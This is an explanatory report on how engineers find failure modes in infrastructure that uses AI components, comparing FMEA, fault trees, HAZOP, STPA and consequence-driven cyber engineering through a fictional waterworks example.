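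| Term | Meaning | At Hillmere's tank |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The underlying cause of an error | A corroded hinge on the sensor's float |
| Failure mode | A particular way in which a part stops doing what it should | The sensor sticks at one reading; it could also drift or go dead |
| Hazard | A situation that could lead to harm | The valve stays 70% open on a quiet night and the tank fills towards the rim |
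| Vulnerability | An internal weakness that lets something outside do damage | The hatch over the float has no lock, so anyone can wedge it |

A fault can lie dormant for years, as the one in the hinge might before the float sticks. People can also foresee a hazard without foreseeing the failure modes that lead to it. Hillmere's engineers fitted the switch near the rim because tanks can overflow, and they didn't need to list every way a sensor can stick.

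### Who could have known

Some failure modes are known but dismissed. NASA had known for two decades that insulating foam broke off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank during launch before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing it to fly with a potential problem unresolved. The Shuttle had just over 4,000 components in the most critical categories.

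Sometimes a failure is unforeseen because the knowledge needed to predict it is divided among different people. A ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after separate groups had made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) explains that none of these groups knew how its choices might interact with the others'. In Virginia in July 2026, each data-centre owner could have looked up when its own building would disconnect, but the combined loss still came without warning.

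Other failure modes could be found in advance, but nobody looks for them. As expected, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during descent. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. Leveson and colleagues blame the designers for not accounting for this interaction. The designers could have found it before launch by tracing what the software would do with the signal.

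The sociologists Charles Perrow and John Downer give different reasons for thinking that some failure modes are impossible to discover with present knowledge.

### Perrow's coincidences

Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Downer (2010) retells the sequence in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck, and its indicator showed the wrong position. Each problem was minor, but together they kept the operators from understanding the reactor's condition in time.

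Perrow's argument is that large systems offer so many possible coincidences that some will happen. Suppose a plant has a billion disastrous combinations of small faults, each independent of the others and with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63%

Perrow expected "normal accidents" in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. He used "normal" to mean inevitable rather than common. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, with little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in one department rarely stops another. In a system with both properties, an accident is likely, but nobody can say which one,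 and the same combination of failures will almost certainly never recur.

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident, so adding more may not help. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of metal installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

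Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents, but reject Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in whole industries. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. Mining and oil refining, which he rated lower, have worse records. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some of his ratings from the accidents themselves. Engineers can also choose looser designs or remove a hazard altogether. This objection is persuasive, since Hillmere can loosen its own coupling just by storing more water, which gives staff longer to respond.

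*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI a broader role makes a system harder to understand and normal accidents more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's theory of such accidents to a particular AI system requires an account of its actual interactions. An advisory system that prints a weekly list of worn pumps adds very little coupling, whereas a learned controller that moves a valve every second adds a lot. Perrow's theory also concerns failures that combine by chance, but an attacker can combine them deliberately.

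### Downer's mistaken theories

On 28 April 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, at 24,000 feet. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the plane. Engineers had designed the metal skin so that any tear would stop at reinforcing straps, and they had allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. They had also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the plane's working life, without a major crack.

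The test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha plane was 19 years old, had poorly bonded metal sheets, and flew through warm, salty air. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined into one crack longer than the design allowed for. Engineers had believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time.

Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a technical belief that was wrong even though people had good reasons to hold it. No test can reproduce every real condition, so engineers have to judge which ones matter using the theory they are testing. These accidents are more likely with new technology, and they are likely to recur because every machine built on the same belief has the same weakness. For that reason, engineers learn far more from them than from Perrow's coincidences.

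Aloha is a debatable example. US investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that caused cracking. Someone could have tested a badly bonded fuselage in salt air, which would make this a failure that nobody looked for. Downer says his argument doesn't depend on Aloha, and he is right, because engineers can't test every belief and some reasonable beliefs are false. But it will often be hard to show that a particular failure was impossible, rather than just expensive, to discover.

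### Organisations that seldom fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. These included two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and the managers of a power grid. They found skilled staff who worried about small problems, learned from mistakes and could act without waiting for a superior. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can call off a landing. According to this research on high-reliability organisations, people who keep looking for problems can avoid the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

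Leveson and colleagues object that these organisations had unusual advantages. They knew almost everything about their equipment, which rarely changed, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Calling off a landing on an aircraft carrier is nearly always safe, but a pilot who does so at a busy airport may come too close to a plane taking off from another runway. Studying only successful organisations also can't show that their habits caused the success.

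Infrastructure also lacks the advantage of control by a single organisation. *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures* points out that much of the research concerns single organisations that control their own equipment, whereas several organisations with competing interests may share an electricity or water system. An AI vendor adds another organisation to that group. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. That aim is sensible, but staff can't build years of experience with a model that its vendor replaces every few months.

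### A grid from the car industry

ISO 21448, an international standard titled *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them is broken. It gives the example of a system that can't correctly perceive its surroundings, and describes such problems as particularly relevant to machine learning. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces these problems to incomplete requirements or technical limits, which cause dangerous behaviour only under a "triggering condition". For a camera, that might be fog.

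The standard sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. For Hillmere's learned valve controller, the grid might look like this:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The morning rush, which it handles well | A stuck level sensor, which makes it overfill the tank |
| Unknown | A combination nobody has considered, which it would handle well | A combination nobody has considered, which it would handle badly |

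Developers have to evaluate known hazardous situations one by one. For unknown ones, they use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) notes that a box's size represents the number of situations in it, not the risk they pose.

The grid carries over to infrastructure well as a set of questions, though it leaves open who has to know something for it to count as known. The statistics carry over badly. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe the standard's worked example, an emergency brake that may stop the car for no reason. The calculation assumes that such events are independent and happen at a constant rate. Suppose Hillmere wants 95% confidence that its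 controller overfills the tank less than once in 100 years. On the same assumptions, if the true rate were exactly once in 100 years:

chance of no overfilling in T years = e^(−T/100)

This falls to 5% when T is about 300, so Hillmere would need about 300 years without an incident. A carmaker can quickly collect a lot of experience from thousands of near-identical cars, but waterworks differ from one another, and the rate changes whenever the town or the model changes.

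The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, and ISO assigns attacks on vehicles to a different standard. A working draft from July 2026 keeps those exclusions and still covers only road vehicles. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) reports that researchers have applied the standard's ideas to driver assistance on railways. A waterworks that used them would have to account for attacks as well, because a float wedged by an attacker gives the controller the same false reading as one jammed by rust.

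### When every part meets its specification

Hillmere's scheduler is the AI that chooses the tank's set point for each hour. Its only objective is to keep the level between two and five metres at the lowest electricity cost. The town normally uses 2,000 cubic metres of water a day. In August its cannery closes, and use drops to 500. The scheduler fills the tank with cheap midday power and keeps it near five metres, or 2,500 cubic metres, so water spends an average of five days in the tank.

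Chlorine in the water kills bacteria but breaks down over time. If standing water loses half its chlorine in a day and the tank is well mixed, then roughly:

chlorine leaving = chlorine entering ÷ (1 + 0.7 × average days in the tank)

Water enters with 0.8 milligrams per litre and now leaves with 0.18, below the town's minimum of 0.2. Bacteria grow in the pipes, and 40 people fall ill.

| Part | Specification | In August |
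|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Accurate to 1 cm | Met |
| Chlorine pump | 0.8 milligrams per litre at the inlet | Met |
| Chlorine sensor | Correct reading at the inlet | Met |
| Scheduler | Two to five metres at the lowest cost | Met |
| Switch near the rim | Close the second valve if water reaches it | Met; water never reached it |

Nobody had specified how long water could stay in the tank. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems engineering to AI, points out that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. Hillmere had also rated the scheduler as non-critical because it couldn't exceed the level limits. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns of the same mistake in cars, where parts rated non-critical can still contribute to hazards.

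Checking each part against its specification would never have found this gap, whether or not we call it a fault in the specification. Avizienis and colleagues count a service as failed when its specification doesn't adequately describe what the system is for, and ISO accepts that people could call such gaps faults.

An operator who retired last year used to lower the tank level to two metres every August, which kept the chlorine at about 0.33, but she never wrote down why.

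### What learned components add

Conventional software could have made the same mistake, but an engineer could have read its rules. A learned component has no complete specification. The vendor gives it a goal and examples, and its behaviour in situations the examples don't cover depends on what it happened to learn. If the vendor trained Hillmere's scheduler on records from January to June, running it in August is also a distribution shift, and good results in spring are weak evidence of how it will perform then.

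*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses inputs from outside the training data as its example of the unknown and unsafe box. Such inputs fit the box only roughly, because people can foresee some of them, as Hillmere's staff can foresee August, and because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and some familiar ones badly.

Shared models add common-cause failures. Suppose 40 towns each use a scheduler with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, more than four in a year is very unlikely. If all 40 run the same model and a single flaw affects them all, there is a 2% chance that they all fail together. The average is 0.8 failures a year either way, but a town can borrow water tankers and laboratory staff from its neighbours only if they are still coping. Buying from two vendors won't help if both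 adapted the same underlying model.

Redundancy can also make people overconfident. The Space Shuttle Challenger had a backup for the seal that failed in 1986, but the main seal's failure led to the backup's failure. Leveson and colleagues write that faith in the backup contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed how far one flaw in ordinary software can spread, disrupting about a third of the hospitals that researchers were monitoring. The case against shared AI models rests mostly on comparisons like these.

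Sharing a model also has an advantage. Downer attributes much of aviation's safety to decades of experience with designs that manufacturers change slowly, so that everyone who flies the same type can learn from one accident. Forty towns with one model could learn from the first failure in the same way, provided that the affected town reports it and the vendor doesn't replace the model before the others can use the lesson.

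### Is "unforeseeable" a fair defence?

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, which is the best argument for excusing people who missed them. Inspectors could have seen the cracks on the Aloha plane without knowing what they meant. Downer observes that nobody punishes scientists when new evidence overturns an idea about cancer. He adds that if people refused to fly until engineers had settled every doubt, they would never fly.

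But the defence can reward ignorance, since a utility that never looks for failure modes can call more of them unforeseen. Downer concedes that organisations might use his idea to escape blame, and he has no simple rule for identifying the honest cases. He describes the work of the British sociologist Barry Turner, who found that people had ignored warnings before every disaster he studied. Perrow's theory doesn't excuse the owners either, because if they know that a system will eventually have some accident, they know enough to ask whether to build it.

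Calling a failure unforeseen is therefore a weak defence for most surprises. It fails if managers dismissed a known problem. If someone else knew, the defence depends on whether anyone asked them, and Hillmere could have asked its retired operator. If nobody looked, it depends on how much effort looking would have taken compared with the possible harm, and simulating one August would have taken an afternoon. A failure mode beyond present knowledge is a good excuse for failing to predict it, but not for failing to prepare, since shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking, as Dulac and colleagues point out.

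Operators also can't excuse a failure as unforeseen for long after it first happens. In 1954 a Comet, an early British jet airliner, broke up over the sea, and investigators couldn't work out why. Comets kept flying, and within four months another broke up from the same cause.

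## Finding failure modes by analysis before a system is built

Hillmere learned about its stale water when 40 people fell ill. Engineers might have found the problem before the town bought the scheduler if they had drawn the system and spent a few afternoons discussing it. *A Model-Based Approach to Security Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017) cites defence estimates that engineers make 70–80% of the decisions affecting safety and security while a project is still a concept. The figure is rough, but moving a sensor on a drawing is much cheaper than digging up a road to move it later.

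Hillmere now plans 1,000 homes on a hill too high for its old tank to supply. A new pumping station will lift water to a hilltop tank holding 500 cubic metres, of which firefighters need 100 in reserve at all times. The design has these parts:

- A sensor measures the tank's level.
- A forecasting model predicts the day's water use from the weather and past use, normally 350 cubic metres between 6 am and 11 pm.
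- An AI scheduler decides every 15 minutes which of two pumps to run. It does most of its pumping at night, when power is cheap.
- A PLC starts and stops the pumps.
- A separate float switch sounds an alarm in the control room when only 50 cubic metres remain. Another, near the rim, cuts the pumps' power.

Nobody has built any of this yet, so the engineers have only drawings to work from.

### Part by part

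The most familiar method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, set out the usual steps. Engineers list each part, the ways it could fail and what would follow. They score each failure for severity, for how often it happens and for how hard it is to detect, and combine the scores into a risk priority number. Hillmere's engineers score from 1 to 10 and multiply:

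| Part and failure mode | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Hard to detect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor sticks at a high reading | Pumps stay off and the tank drains | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
| Forecast is too low | Tank starts the day with too little water | 6 | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| Low-level alarm stays silent | Nobody knows the tank is draining | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Radio link fails | Scheduler works from old readings | 7 | 4 | 2 | 56 |
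| One pump burns out | The other takes over | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

The stuck sensor ranks highest, so Hillmere adds a second sensor of a different type. FMEA works well for producing lists of such fixes, and a small utility can use the method without much training.

The product can rank a deadly failure below a minor one. A failure that could kill people (10), almost never happens (1) and is hard to detect (8) gets 80, while a nuisance with scores of 4, 6 and 4 gets 96. Sensible teams therefore look at every severe row, whatever its product.

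Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part of a system can fail, which is hard to do for a trained model. A pump can fail in perhaps a dozen ways, most of which engineers have seen, but an entry such as "forecast is too low" covers countless situations and doesn't help anyone work out which ones will occur. FMEA also considers failures one at a time, so it misses what happens when a sensor sticks and an alarm fails to sound at the same time.

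### Backwards from the harm

Fault trees bring such failures together. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. The analysts begin with one harm and work backwards through its causes, using AND where it takes all of them and OR where any one is enough. For Hillmere's new tank:

- The tank runs dry if the pumps don't refill it AND nobody corrects this in time.
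- The pumps don't refill it if the level sensor sticks high (0.1 times a year), OR the forecast is far too low (0.3 times a year), OR the pumps lose power (0.1 times a year).
- Nobody corrects it if the alarm stays silent (1 time in 100) OR the operator acts too late (3 times in 100).

Small chances joined by OR roughly add, and independent ones joined by AND multiply:

(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1) × (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.02 times a year

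The homes should therefore run out of water about once in 50 years. The analysts then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of events that are enough to cause the harm. There are six here, and each pairs one of the three supply problems with one of the two failures to correct it.

The cut sets are often more useful than the total. Suppose a designer saves money by removing the separate float switch and triggering the alarm from the level sensor instead. A sensor stuck high now empties the tank and also keeps the alarm from sounding, so it becomes a cut set on its own. The tank runs dry 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.116 times a year, or about once in nine years. The FMEA shows this only if somebody thinks to write "no alarm either" in the sensor's row.

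The forecast figure is the least reliable number in the tree. Nobody lives on the hill yet, so 0.3 is a guess about how a model will handle customers it has no records of. If the forecast is far too low three times a year, the tank runs dry once in about eight years. Real calculations can be wrong by much more. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe an aircraft battery whose maker expected a cell to vent gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

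Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer for sabotage here too, as it did for Hillmere's old tank, but the tree is still useful without them. For each pair of events, engineers can ask whether one group of people could cause both, and put the alarm out of reach of anyone who has access to the sensor. Security engineers draw a similar diagram, called an attack tree, whose events are an attacker's steps. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) uses fault and attack trees together to examine a water network.

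But a fault tree covers only the harm at its top. Hillmere's tree leaves out overflows and stale water, and its lower branches contain only causes that somebody already suspected.

### "More", "less" and "late"

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is designed to widen the range of possible failures a team considers. The British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. The team combines each quantity in the design with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", so it has to consider "late level reading" even if nobody would have thought of it otherwise. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) calls this systematic brainstorming.

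| Quantity | Guide word | Meaning at the station | Possible result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level reading | More | Reading is higher than the water | Pumps stay off | Compare inflow with outflow |
| Level reading | Late | Reading is correct but an hour old | Scheduler misses a rapid drop | Show the time of each reading |
| Forecast | Less | Homes use more than predicted | Too little water at 6 am | Minimum overnight level |
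| Pump command | Late | Pump starts after the level is already too low | Fire reserve is short | PLC starts a pump at a fixed level |
| Pump command | More | Pump keeps running when the tank is full | Overflow | Switch near the rim cuts the power |
| Alarm | No | Alarm doesn't sound | Nobody intervenes | Weekly test |

Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, applied HAZOP to the gates that release water from a dam. They examined five quantities, including the measured water level and the command to the gate, and found 18 deviations. The results of a HAZOP depend a good deal on the guide words the team starts with. None of theirs concerned timing, so a correct command that arrives too late is not listed as a separate deviation.

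The analysis can still cover outcomes whose causes the team never considered. Frempong-Kore and colleagues recount how hackers opened the floodgates of a dam at Bremanger in Norway in April 2025. About 7.2 million litres escaped in four hours before the operators regained control, and nobody was hurt, largely because the river was far below flood level. A team that listed "gate opens further than intended" as a failure mode would have anticipated this outcome even if they were thinking only of worn brakes, and a mechanical stop on the gate works against either cause.

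Deliberate combinations of failures are harder to find because each row is considered alone. At Hillmere, the alarm protects against a level reading that is too high, and the weekly test protects against a failed alarm. If one person falsifies the reading while another disables the alarm, neither safeguard helps that night. Frempong-Kore and colleagues make the same point about the dam, where a false low reading and a suppressed alarm are each ordinary rows but are dangerous together.

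Checking every pair soon becomes impractical, as it does for grid planners. It's quicker to list what the safeguards share, such as a network, power supply, room or key, and start with the pairs that one physical visit or one cyber intrusion could defeat.

Frempong-Kore and colleagues used a bow-tie diagram to analyze the dam's safeguards. The diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, with barriers against its causes on the left and barriers against its consequences on the right. Managers find such diagrams easy to read, but barriers in separate boxes look independent even when they all depend on the same network.

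### Control rather than failure

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, whether or not any part has broken. Leveson and Thomas describe how car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The cars crossed with their engines off, so they couldn't drive off at the other end. An FMEA of the device or the ferry would have found nothing wrong, since both were working.

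The analysis has four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** Hillmere's losses are people falling ill or getting hurt, firefighters finding no water, and flood damage. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The station has three hazards: the tank holds less than 100 cubic metres, the tank overflows, and the water gets too old. "The level sensor sticks" is a cause, not a hazard. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards, so that the list is short enough to check. Reversing each hazard gives a rule, such as "the tank must always hold at least 100 cubic metres".

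The engineers draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Operators set limits for the scheduler, the scheduler commands the PLC, and the PLC switches the pumps. Level readings and water-use records come back up. The drawing should also include repair crews, because they can close valves. Adding them shows that no arrow runs from the crews to the scheduler or the forecasting model.

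**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. For "start a pump":

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Scheduler doesn't start a pump when the tank is heading below the fire reserve |
| Given | Scheduler starts a pump when the tank is full |
| Wrong time or order | Scheduler starts a pump only after the reserve has been used |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Scheduler stops a pump before the tank holds enough for the day |

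Each entry must include the situation that makes the command unsafe, since a command such as starting a pump is usually right. Analysts keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits at least one of them. Analysts may still miss some unsafe situations.

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the engineers ask why each unsafe action might happen. Often the controller is working from a wrong picture of the plant. Why would the scheduler leave the pumps off while the tank drains? With the repair crew in the drawing, somebody suggests this:

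1. From Tuesday to Thursday, a crew partly closes the main below the tank to mend a joint. The homes make do with 225 cubic metres a day.
2. The forecasting model learns from recorded use, so it predicts 225 for Friday.
3. Overnight, the scheduler fills the tank to 325, enough for the forecast plus the fire reserve.
4. On Friday the main is fully open and the homes want their usual 350. The level drops faster than planned, but the forecast for the remaining hours stays low, so the scheduler waits for cheap night-time power.
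5. The tank drops below the fire reserve during the day. The alarm sounds only at 50 cubic metres, and if nobody responds the tank is dry before 11 pm.

Every part met its specification. The model predicted recorded use, which was low because the crew had restricted it. All three earlier methods could include a low forecast, but none of them connected it to the repair crew. A HAZOP might have done so if someone from the crew had taken part.

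Hillmere could have crews report their work and leave those days out of the model's data. A simpler fix is to fill the tank to at least 450 every night, whatever the forecast, which also protects against low forecasts from causes nobody has thought of. The town then has to check that the extra water doesn't get too old, which is another hazard on its list.

The last step also covers correct commands that have no effect. If a technician leaves a pump in manual mode, the scheduler may send "start" and count the pump as running. The PLC should report whether water is flowing, as well as whether it received the command.

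Ordinary STPA may still not be detailed enough for learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares it with an extended version that also models how developers build and train the model. The extended version found hazards that the ordinary one missed, but took longer. The people who devised the extension also made the comparison, but the repair-week scenario supports their finding because it began with what went into the training data.

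### Adding an attacker

The security extension, STPA-Sec, changes only the fourth step, where the analysts also ask whether somebody could cause each scenario on purpose. An intruder might falsify the water-use records or block the start command. The engineers don't have to guess who would attack Hillmere or why, because they begin with the losses. The overnight minimum also protects against a falsified forecast, as long as the intruder can't change the minimum.

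*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for ignoring confidentiality and giving analysts too little guidance. The theft of a copy of the station's plans causes no hazard by itself, so analysts could easily overlook it.

A bigger problem for hybrid attacks is that a control structure doesn't usually capture physical proximity or how a fire would spread, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. Hillmere's drawing shows the level sensor and the low-level alarm on separate arrows, but both cables run through one cabinet on the hill, and anyone who opens it can interfere with both. Hillmere should compare the control structure with a site plan that shows rooms, cable routes, power supplies and who holds the keys. Otherwise this method, though the best at finding interactions, could miss the one that matters most in a hybrid attack.

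### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, took a different approach after years of looking for weaknesses in energy systems. Its researchers concluded that nobody could repair them all. According to Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, they began work on an alternative in 2016 with $300,000 of the laboratory's own money. Their method has four phases:

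1. Choose the outcomes the organisation could least survive.
2. Map the systems those outcomes depend on.
3. Work out what an attacker would need in order to cause them.
4. Change the design so that digital means can't cause them. Where that is impossible, make an attack easier to detect, contain and recover from.

Teams start by assuming that a skilled, well-equipped attacker already has access. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, advise them to concentrate on an event's impact rather than on the likelihood of an attack. They score each possible event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as the area affected, the duration and the danger to people. Hillmere uses three criteria and simply adds the scores:

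| Outcome | Area | Duration | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank overflows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tank runs dry for one evening | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Both pumps wrecked, with a 12-week wait for new ones | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

A burnt-out pump had the lowest risk score in the FMEA because the other pump takes over. In this analysis, the loss of both pumps ranks first. The earlier analyses left it out because two pumps seldom fail at once by accident, but the same PLC controls both, so an attack on it could disable them together.

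The engineers know that running a pump without water at its inlet can damage it. They add a pressure switch on each inlet that cuts the pump's power directly and has no network connection. Freeman and colleagues call a change like this a "protection". Their example is a float switch, like the one near the rim of Hillmere's new tank, which keeps an attacker from overfilling a tank "by cyber means alone".

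In a hybrid attack, an accomplice could still tamper with the switches on site, so the station also needs a good lock. A spare pump in another building would shorten the outage, whatever disabled the first two.

Freeman and colleagues also warn that design changes can bring new risks. A faulty pressure switch would stop a healthy pump, so the switches need their own rows in the FMEA.

If a town ignores likelihood, it could spend its whole budget guarding against an attack that nobody would ever attempt. But the probabilities of attacks are mostly guesses anyway, and a short list of disasters gives a small utility somewhere to start. Oberhaus reports that a natural gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline narrowed its concern to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets. The laboratory first tried the method with the utility Florida Power and Light, and has since carried out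 more than 35 training and security projects. The laboratory, which developed the method, calls the Florida trial a success, but Oberhaus gives no figures for how much risk any of this work removed.

Teams using the method also discard any event that digital means can't cause. This suits the method's purpose, but it excludes events such as a flood that only a saboteur with a digger could cause. Slow harms like stale water may score too low to stay on the list.

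### What each method finds and misses

| Method | Finds most easily | Interactions between working parts | Deliberate combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Single parts that need a backup or better inspection | Misses most of them | Misses them, because each row has one failure |
| Fault tree | Groups of failures that cause one harm, and parts they share | Includes those that analysts already suspect | Shows which pairs are enough, but the probabilities no longer hold |
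| HAZOP | Wrong, missing or late readings and commands | Finds some, if the right people are in the room | Lists the pieces in separate rows |
| STPA with its security extension | Unsafe commands from working equipment or people | Finds them best, if the drawing is complete | Considers attackers in each scenario, but can miss parts that are physically close |
| Consequence-driven engineering | Disasters worth designing out | Finds those that lead to a chosen disaster | Assumes a capable attacker, but a protection may stop only the digital half |

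A small utility that has only one afternoon for the analysis should probably spend it on the worst outcomes. With a week, it could add the control structure and a site plan, then use an FMEA for the equipment that turns out to matter.

### Measured comparisons

That advice is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner knew of no earlier controlled experiment comparing fault trees, FMEA and STPA, so they ran one with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven each used every method once, on the software for a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning. The students had two hours of training on each method and two hours for each task.

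| Method | Share of the safety requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did best on both measures. The three shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they apparently compare the lengths of the students' lists. They don't measure what proportion of the real dangers each method found, or whether the items were correct. The types in the second column came partly from a classification by Leveson, who developed STPA, and that may have favoured STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had only nine group reports, all from beginners. None of the tasks involved an attacker, and HAZOP wasn't tested.

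STPA's lead over FMEA also shrinks when measured per minute. The students' lists grew by about 0.38 percentage points a minute with STPA, 0.35 with FMEA and 0.26 with fault trees.

Leveson and Thomas go much further, writing that in every evaluation STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, at much lower cost. Leveson (2003) had already judged an STPA more complete than a fault tree, in a paper that also used the method to design the management of a public water system. The handbook gives no figures, and its claim about cost conflicts with the Stuttgart result, where STPA took about a third longer than fault trees. Experienced analysts may well be faster than students, but the evidence that STPA finds more kinds of software problem is stronger than the evidence that it saves time.

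### Language models as assistants

All these methods are slow, and much of the work is filling in tables. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that this makes the work suitable for language models to do. Each step is a small, defined task, and a reviewer can trace every entry back to a loss. Other structured methods share these features, and trials listed in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cover both HAZOP and STPA.

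*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes an STPA tool built around language models. A model first drafts the losses, hazards and control structure. To prevent omissions, the tool then creates an empty slot for each combination of command and type of unsafe action, such as giving the command too late. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply.

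Without guardrails, according to the researchers, such tools cite safety standards that don't exist or don't apply, write rules too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", and keep no record of which prompt produced which result. An early version of the comparison between two models reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. For example, one might write "station PLC" and the other "pump controller".

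The researchers tested the tool by having it analyse its own design, for which they had written 29 principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together arrived at 26 of them and a weaker pair of models arrived at 15, so more capable models should make better assistants. Detailed instructions for safety analysis raised the researchers' safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, but a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it.

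None of the study's four main findings compares the tool with human analysts, so the study doesn't show whether a utility would miss fewer hazards by using it. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. If each took ten minutes to check, an engineer would need about 30 hours for the longest list.

A table can also omit a failure mode even when every slot is full. Tetteh and colleagues guarantee a slot for every command in the control structure, but a model draws up that structure. If the model leaves out Hillmere's repair crew, the table will not cover the half-closed main.

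## Finding failure modes by testing, exercises and investigation

Testing can reveal failures that analysts left out of their system diagram, but only if the causes are present in what the engineers test. For example, if a repair crew leaves a water main half closed, homes uphill get less water even if the diagram doesn't include the crew.

### From a simulator to the real station

A simulator is a program that calculates how equipment would behave. Hillmere's engineers could use one to simulate a year at the new pumping station in a few minutes, including droughts, fires and burnt-out pumps, without putting anyone's water supply at risk. But a simulator contains only what its programmers put in. If they modelled the amount of water but not its chlorine, the simulation wouldn't show a problem even if the tank held stale water for a month.

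Simulators are especially good for testing combinations of failures, because they can run more attacks than any site could stage with real guards. In 2026, Sandia National Laboratories used one to test a hypothetical reactor site with four kinds of security device, each either working or disabled by a digital attack, which gives 16 cases. The defenders won at least 96% of the simulated attacks in 12 cases, about 65% in two, and about 16% in the other two.

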